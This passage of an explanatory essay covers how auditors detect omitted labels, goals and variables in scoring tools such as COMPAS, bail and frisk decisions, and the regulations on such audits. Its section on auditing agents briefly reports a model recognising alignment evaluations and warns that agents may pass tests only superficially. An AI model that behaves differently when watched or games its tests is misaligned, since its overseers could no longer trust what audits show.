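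3. Rank the outcomes for each person from the smallest loss to the largest.
4. Average the rank of the unacceptable outcome across everyone, and compare it with the averages that result from randomly shuffling each person's losses between the outcomes.

A high average rank means the score predicts the unacceptable outcome less well than it predicts the acceptable ones, so the tool passes. If the tool does not pass, the result is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small. With only one acceptable outcome, the test compares the two losses directly.

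Coston tried this test on data about American law students. The score used admission test results and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. Gender had the largest loss for 45.7 per cent of students and the smallest for 2.4 per cent, so the score passed for gender. Race had the smallest loss for 91 per cent, so the test did not establish discriminant validity for race. A second model, trained to hide race, did not pass either.

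The 91 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 93 per cent of the students were white. If the score consisted of random numbers, Step 1 would give every student a 93 per cent probability of being white, with a loss of 0.07 for each white student. It would also give every student a 50 per cent probability of above-median grades, with a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore have a smaller loss than grades for the 93 per cent of students who were white, even though the score contained no information about either.

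Coston's additional test with family income suggests the same problem. The score barely identified students from the highest income group, with an AUC of 0.54 against 0.65 for overall grades. But the loss was smaller for income than for grades for 92 per cent of students, roughly the share outside that group.

The concern about race remains, because AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is. The AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for first-year grades. A law school would have good reason to worry about this score, but the test needs a better way to compare common and rare outcomes.

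In the criminal justice example, Coston tested whether COMPAS predicted rearrest within two years better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25 or Black. COMPAS passed neither comparison. For race, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this favourable if the null hypothesis were true) was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025. The limit was half the usual 0.05 because Coston was testing two hypotheses, and each additional test creates another chance to pass by luck. If race had been the only hypothesis, COMPAS would have passed.

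Even a clear pass would give little information about crime, because the outcome measured was rearrest. The data also cover only defendants who were free to reoffend, but courts use such scores for all defendants.

The auditor also has to choose the right unacceptable outcome. The care-management score predicted cost well, so it might have passed a test that treated race as the unacceptable outcome. To find its fault, an auditor would have had to treat illness as the acceptable outcome and cost as the unacceptable one.

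### Audits can leave out variables too

Suppose an auditor finds that a bank refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants. If the two groups have different payment histories and the auditor has no record of them, the audit itself has omitted-variable bias, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the gap is due to discrimination.

An auditor who controls for everything on record can hide discrimination. Jung and colleagues illustrate this problem, called included-variable bias, with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company considered only workers with a high school diploma for promotion. This excluded many Black workers, although a diploma had little to do with doing the job well. US law calls such an unjustified difference disparate impact, and it can be illegal even if unintended.

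Suppose 100 white and 100 Black workers are equally good at their jobs, but 80 of the white workers and 40 of the Black workers have a diploma. The company promotes half of the workers with a diploma and none of the others, so it promotes 40 white and 20 Black workers. An auditor who controls for the diploma will find no gap, because the company promoted half of the diploma holders in each group. Controlling for the diploma hides the effect of requiring one, which is what caused the harm. The Apple Card inquiry ran a similar risk when it compared women and men with equivalent credit characteristics.

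Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression, in which recorded facts count only to the extent that they predict the outcome that justifies the decision. They applied it to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York from 2008 to 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person is carrying a weapon, so the relevant risk is that a frisk would find one. The method has three steps:

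1. Take the stops from 2008 and 2009 in which officers frisked someone, and use all the recorded facts, including race, to predict whether they found a weapon.
2. Use this model to estimate the risk for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, then compare how often officers frisked people of different races with the same estimated risk.
3. Use sensitivity analysis to check whether something that officers noticed but did not record could explain the difference.

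The second step fits this equation:

log odds of a frisk = effect of group + function of estimated risk

| What the comparison controls for | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, relative to white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 |
| All recorded facts | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | About 2 |

Controlling for every recorded fact made the gap look small because some of those facts, such as "furtive movements", were related to race but hardly predicted weapons. Controlling for risk instead made the gap larger than in the raw data because the white pedestrians whom police stopped were more likely to be armed. The model estimated that 2.7 per cent of them carried a weapon, compared with 1.5 per cent of the Black pedestrians and 1.7 per cent of the Hispanic pedestrians who were stopped.

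The gap remained when the researchers assumed a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. They had first tested a factor of this strength on simulated data with a known gap, after removing 20 recorded reasons for stops from the data. The resulting range of estimates included the true gap.

The method works only if the decision has a clear, measurable purpose. Someone could argue that frisks also deter crime in dangerous areas, in which case the audit would itself omit a payoff. When the researchers also controlled for location, the odds ratio stayed at about 2.0 for Black pedestrians and fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians.

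Risk-adjusted regression also depends on a good label. If an auditor of the care-management programme had measured risk by predicted cost, patients of both races with the same predicted cost would have had about the same access, and the audit would have found little wrong.

### How much of New York's release gap is disparate impact?

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found a way to control for risk without estimating it for each defendant. They studied 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges decided between 2008 and 2013. Among cases in the same court and period, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. They asked how much of this gap would remain between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct (a missed hearing or a new arrest).

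The researchers needed the average risk of misconduct in each group, including those whom judges had jailed. Because cases reach judges almost at random, they could extrapolate from the pattern among lenient judges to a release rate of 100 per cent, as Angelova and colleagues did in their study of overrides. The resulting estimates were 34.6 per cent for white defendants and 43.6 per cent for Black defendants.

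In a simplified example of how these averages help, a judge sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants, whose average risks of misconduct are 30 and 40 per cent. She releases 78 white defendants, 15 of whom commit misconduct, and 66 Black defendants, 18 of whom do.

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 78 of 100 (78%) | 66 of 100 (66%) | 12 points |
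| Those who would not commit misconduct | 63 of 70 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 10 points |
| Those who would commit misconduct | 15 of 30 (50%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 5 points |

The court records contain the number released in each row. The totals in the last two rows come from the estimated average risks, so nobody has to know which of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct. The researchers then average the last two gaps, with weights based on m, the average risk among all defendants:

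disparate impact = (1 − m) × gap among those who would not commit misconduct + m × gap among those who would

Here m is 0.35, so the disparate impact is 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 5 = 8.25 points. The remaining 3.75 points of the 12-point gap come from the difference in average risk.

In the New York data, disparate impact accounted for 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62 per cent. This was the most conservative of three estimates, and the other two, which extrapolated from lenient judges in simpler ways, were both 79 per cent. When Arnold and colleagues also controlled for facts such as criminal history and type of crime, the 4.2-point estimate shrank by 17 per cent, a measure of included-variable bias.

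About 87 per cent of the judges had a disparate impact against Black defendants. If the estimate for white defendants is right, the average risk of Black defendants would have to be 51.6 per cent instead of 43.6 per cent for the overall effect to be zero, so the finding doesn't depend on a precise estimate of risk.

The study treats recorded misconduct as actual misconduct, but whether a defendant is arrested again depends partly on the police. If police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same behaviour, the estimated racial difference in risk is too large, and the study may understate how unequally judges treat people who behave alike. The researchers chose to measure only the discrimination that bail decisions add to any that came earlier. Their calculation needs only decisions and outcomes, so it could also compare judges with an algorithm.

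### Which test finds which omission

An auditor's choice of test depends partly on what the developer or court will share. None of these tests requires the program code.

| Test | Data and access needed | Omissions it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Compare people with equal scores | Scores, group membership and several independent outcomes for the same people | The label. Also missing information about the person if it affects groups differently, and an omitted goal if someone has recorded it |
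| Change one fact | A way to calculate scores for invented people, and expert knowledge of the right direction | Past treatment. Also an omitted goal if it is linked to a feature, such as age |
| Discriminant validity | Scores, at least one acceptable outcome and the suspected unacceptable one for the same people | The label, if the auditor suspects the right alternative |
| Risk-adjusted regression | All recorded facts, every decision, and outcomes for people who received one of the decisions | Missing information about the person, if the auditor's records contain it |
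| Compare judges | Near-random assignment to many judges, some of them very lenient, with decisions, group membership and outcomes | Unequal decisions caused by missing information about the person, even when many outcomes are unrecorded |

Unrecorded outcomes are the hardest of the five kinds to investigate. The comparison of judges deals with them directly, but few organisations assign cases at random to decision makers who differ as much in leniency as those judges did. Sensitivity analysis can show how much the missing outcomes might matter, but it can't recover them.

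Statistics alone cannot establish that an omitted goal belongs in the score. Anyone can change a patient's age in the liver calculator and see that younger patients score lower. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the scheme should count the years of life they would gain beyond the first five.

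## Who must audit, and what should follow a failed audit

Tests for left-out factors help only if someone is required to run them and can get the data. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act is the closest any law comes to requiring a check of the label and the goal. Its rules for decision tools have not yet started to apply, and they mostly leave the checking to the company that built the tool.

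### What the EU will ask developers to write down

The AI Act classes many tools that affect people's lives as high-risk, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for these stand-alone tools to 2 December 2027. They had been due in August 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). The requirements for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028.

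A tool already in use when the requirements take effect will have to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore keep using an unchanged credit-scoring tool indefinitely without meeting the requirements.

Where the requirements do apply, they cover the label. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The developer of a care-management score would have to state the assumption that medical cost represents medical need, and a reader could then object. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases, especially where a tool's outputs influence its future inputs. That wording fits a hospital whose treatment decisions end up in the next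 model's training data.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* also requires the technical documentation to state "what the system is designed to optimise for", how the developer labelled the data, and why the chosen measures of performance are appropriate.

The weak point in these audits is that, under the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers of most stand-alone high-risk tools, including those for credit and criminal justice, assess themselves without any outside body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, shows that the developer examines its own documentation to decide whether the tool complies. The people who chose cost as the label would therefore also judge whether it was a good choice. The Commission can bring in outside assessors later.

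The act also leaves developers to work out how to look for bias. Ceccon and colleagues complain that it requires sufficient efforts without defining what counts as sufficient in practice. The act does require training data to be sufficiently representative, but a dataset can represent every group in the right proportions and still contain the wrong label.

A 2026 amendment makes audits easier. To compare groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to which, but European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity or health. Developers of high-risk tools may now use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions that include deleting it afterwards. The amendment extends this permission to businesses that use high-risk tools and to companies with other AI systems, but explicitly does not require them to look for bias.

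### What American law requires

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care and to assess the impact of high-risk tools every year. The state repealed it before it could take effect in June 2026 (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

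The new law is mostly about explanations. Developers must tell the businesses that use a tool what it is for, what categories of data they trained it on and what limitations they know of. Someone who is refused a loan or a job must receive a plain description of the tool's part in the decision. They can correct wrong facts about themselves and ask a person to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must not simply defer to the tool, and needs access to information about its intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors.

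The law doesn't require anyone to test the tool, state its label or justify its goal. A bad label could count as a known limitation, but only if the developer had already discovered it. An applicant can correct a wrong income figure, but the right to correction doesn't cover scores or predictions.

The exemptions also apply to most of the tools in the medical cases. Medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees are largely exempt, and so are hospitals and their contractors, except when they hire staff. The covered decisions include lending, insurance, housing and public benefits, but not bail or sentencing.

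Federal credit law used to give lenders a stronger reason to check for discriminatory effects. Its "effects test" banned disparate impact, so a lender had to ask whether a variable such as a college's default rate met a legitimate business need that a less harmful variable could not meet as well. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed dropping the test in November 2025 and removed it from its rules effective 21 July 2026.

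Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race or sex. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the regulator's reading of the underlying statute. States can also act under their own laws, as Massachusetts did in a settlement that requires Earnest to test annually, but that settlement binds only Earnest.

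Even the effects test did not cover whether default was the right thing to predict. A regulator can put a missing goal into a rule, as Britain's affordability rules do with the borrower's welfare.

American rules for clinical tools focus on inputs. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health care. A 2024 regulation under that section required hospitals, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The care-management score used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to consider it. But the regulation would have directed the hospital to those two inputs rather than to the label, where the fault was.

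From January 2025, a separate federal rule required makers of certified medical-record software to let users see a predictive tool's purpose, output, inputs and test results. A doctor who learns that a tool's output is predicted cost can then object to it. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping this requirement. The FDA reviews some predictive software as medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes many tools that advise doctors and let them check the reasons for the advice.

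| Rule | Timing | Does anyone have to examine the label? | Does anyone have to examine the goal? | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk tools | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, by documenting what the data are assumed to measure | Yes, by documenting what the tool optimises for | Mostly the developer |
| Colorado's new law | From January 2027 | No | No, only the intended use has to be stated | No one before use |
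| Federal credit rules | Effects test removed in July 2026 | No | No | Regulators and courts, for unequal treatment |
| Section 1557 rule for clinical tools | From May 2025 | No, only certain inputs | No | The hospital |

### Who can get at the data

University researchers, journalists and patients found several of the faults described earlier. Neither the EU's act nor Colorado's gives such people a right to the scores and outcomes they would need to find further faults.

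Public bodies have more access. In the EU, authorities that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain a tool's documentation through the national regulator. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can order companies to open their systems, inspect their premises, question staff and appoint independent auditors. But its powers mainly cover systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and systems on very large online platforms. They exclude tools for courts and some tools that banks and police forces provide, so national regulators have to supervise those.

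Documentation alone would often not be enough. Researchers needed the hospital's medical records to examine the care-management score, and a developer may never have held those records. An auditor who can only demand documents from the developer could read that the score uses cost to represent need, find the reasoning plausible, and have no way to check it.

Enforcement also takes staff. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. A company can comply fully by sending accurate notices, even if its tool predicts the wrong thing.

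### Outside auditors for frontier developers

Companies that build the most capable general models face different duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes SB 315 as similar to New York's law, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. An auditor under a law like SB 315 would most naturally check whether a company follows its safety framework. The audit could cover how the company chooses training objectives only if the framework does.

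The federal arrangement is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire auditors before the standards for the audits are settled. These deadlines implement the White House accord that companies signed in September. The phrase "internal controls" suggests a review of procedures, such as who can approve a release. It could also include objectives, but no review of them has been announced so far.

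European law is also more explicit here, requiring developers of general-purpose models to document what a model is designed to optimise for, as the annex reproduced by Mishcon de Reya shows. For a chatbot, an accurate answer might be that it optimises the output of a reward model trained on raters' choices. That answer would give the formal objective, but it would not reveal that the raters were mostly well-off or that half of them had different instructions. To find such omissions, an auditor would need the raters' comparisons, their instructions and some information about who they were.

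### When the audited system is an agent

A bail score does one job, so an auditor can write down its label, ask what else affects that label, and run every past case through the formula. An AI agent may do tasks as different as booking travel and rewriting a company's billing software. A good result depends on the task and on things the user never mentioned, so the auditor has no single label to compare with a single intended outcome.

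Auditors have to sample tasks, and samples miss rare failures. Suppose an agent damages something its user cares about in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of showing no damage (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). Over a million real tasks, the same agent would do damage about 100 times. Choosing difficult test cases helps, but then the auditor has to guess where the omission is.

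A formula gives the same answer whether an auditor or a court enters the data, but an agent may behave differently when it is being audited. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere, although it does not establish that the model behaved differently as a result.

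Records from actual use can partly make up for this. An auditor could examine what an agent did on real tasks, which files and settings it changed, and whether users later had to undo its work. Like checking a hospital score against blood tests, this uses evidence that the system wasn't trained on. But the auditor can find damage this way only after it has happened.

Agents also complicate audits of ordinary scores, since an agent may have chosen the score's label. In the documentation the EU requires, the developer's staff will explain that choice. The farming trial suggests that they may repeat the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent, so a well-argued rationale is poor evidence that anyone considered the alternatives. An auditor could ask for the conversation that led to the choice, or have someone choose a label for the same task without the agent and compare the two labels.

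### Should tools like these exist at all?

Most of these laws assume that a faulty tool should be corrected. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, challenge that assumption. They define predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and to make a decision about that person from the prediction. From 387 reports, articles and web pages they picked eight consequential examples, including COMPAS, and tested each against seven objections:

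- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- Developers can't easily measure what they really care about.
- The training data rarely match the setting in which people use the tool.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict with any method.
- Changes to the algorithm cannot remove unequal accuracy between groups.
- A proper right to contest decisions costs so much that it cancels the savings.
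- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence for every objection in every example, and argue that developers cannot overcome the objections by redesigning a tool. They conclude that such tools should count as illegitimate until proven otherwise. This would shift the burden of proof from critics, who must now show that a tool does harm, to developers, who would have to show that it doesn't or abandon the project.

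They illustrate this with an imaginary state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. The state expects 15 per cent fewer accidents among teenagers and 10 per cent more teenage drivers. But accidents are rare, so the developers train the model on speeding violations instead, and it works less well than planned. Neighbourhood and wealth predict risk, so poorer teenagers lose out, and some families move house to improve their teenager's score. Teenagers who pass think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks. Teenagers also can't plan ahead, because they don't know when they will be allowed to drive.

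An age limit is also a crude prediction, since it treats every 15-year-old as dangerous and every 16-year-old who passes the driving test as safe. But everybody can understand it, plan around it and argue about it. Wang and colleagues add that simple formulas people can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning.

Defenders of scores reply that the alternative is usually a person, who also leaves things out. Wang and colleagues themselves say that prediction appeals because human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and biased, and because people don't have to state what they are aiming for. A score has a stated target that outsiders can test. Ludwig and Mullainathan add that most of the faults come from poor construction, which developers can avoid.

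### Testing both positions against the cases

The bail research supports the reply. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool they overrode, and New York's judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A court that dropped its score because of an omission would return the decision to judges, whose own omissions are harder to see. The problem is even harder with livers, because the NHS has to rank patients somehow, and every ranking depends on some view of how long each patient will live.

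Redesign can greatly reduce even some faults that would count as basic on Wang and colleagues' list, so the claim that it cannot help is too strong. A new label removed most of the bias in the care-management score, at least on past data, and Epic's second sepsis model depends much less on doctors' suspicions than the first did.

People can measure and fix a score's faults, as the reply says, but those faults may still last for years. The liver score's five-year limit was still in force a decade after patients objected to it, and many hospitals kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after the company released a better one. In both cases, nobody had a deadline for fixing the fault.

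Wang and colleagues are also right that prediction alone is rarely enough. They say they found no real problem in which a decision maker could ignore the effects of the decision, and they dispute the hip and knee surgery example that Kleinberg and colleagues used to argue the opposite. The asthma, radiotherapy and care-management examples support their view.

Their proposal about the burden of proof is therefore sounder than their presumption against the whole category. A requirement to justify cost as a measure of need would have forced the care-management developer to compare cost with health in each group, the comparison that exposed the fault. Whatever replaces the tool should have to meet the same requirement. Otherwise a regulator could replace a score that misjudges 20 patients in 100 with a procedure that misjudges 30, because nobody had counted the procedure's errors.

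What should follow a failed audit then depends on what was left out:

- If someone can measure the intended outcome, as with illness, the regulator can order a new label by a fixed date. Until then, the tool should stay in use only if the available alternative is worse.
- If nobody can measure it well, as with crime, retraining will not settle the matter. A court can limit what the score may justify, for example by using it to offer support and not to detain people.
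- If the dispute is about the goal, as with the liver score, the developer should not settle it alone. A public body has to decide which benefits count, publish the decision and set a date for the change.

An agent that fails an audit calls for more caution than a faulty score does. A faulty score usually keeps making the same kind of error while its developers work on a replacement, so a regulator can estimate the harm from waiting. That harm is much harder to estimate for an agent, which can meet new situations and find new ways to sacrifice whatever its objective omits. It is safer to suspend the agent from the affected tasks before repairing it. The second audit needs tasks that neither the developer nor the agent has seen, because training the agent to pass the original test may fix only the cases in that test.
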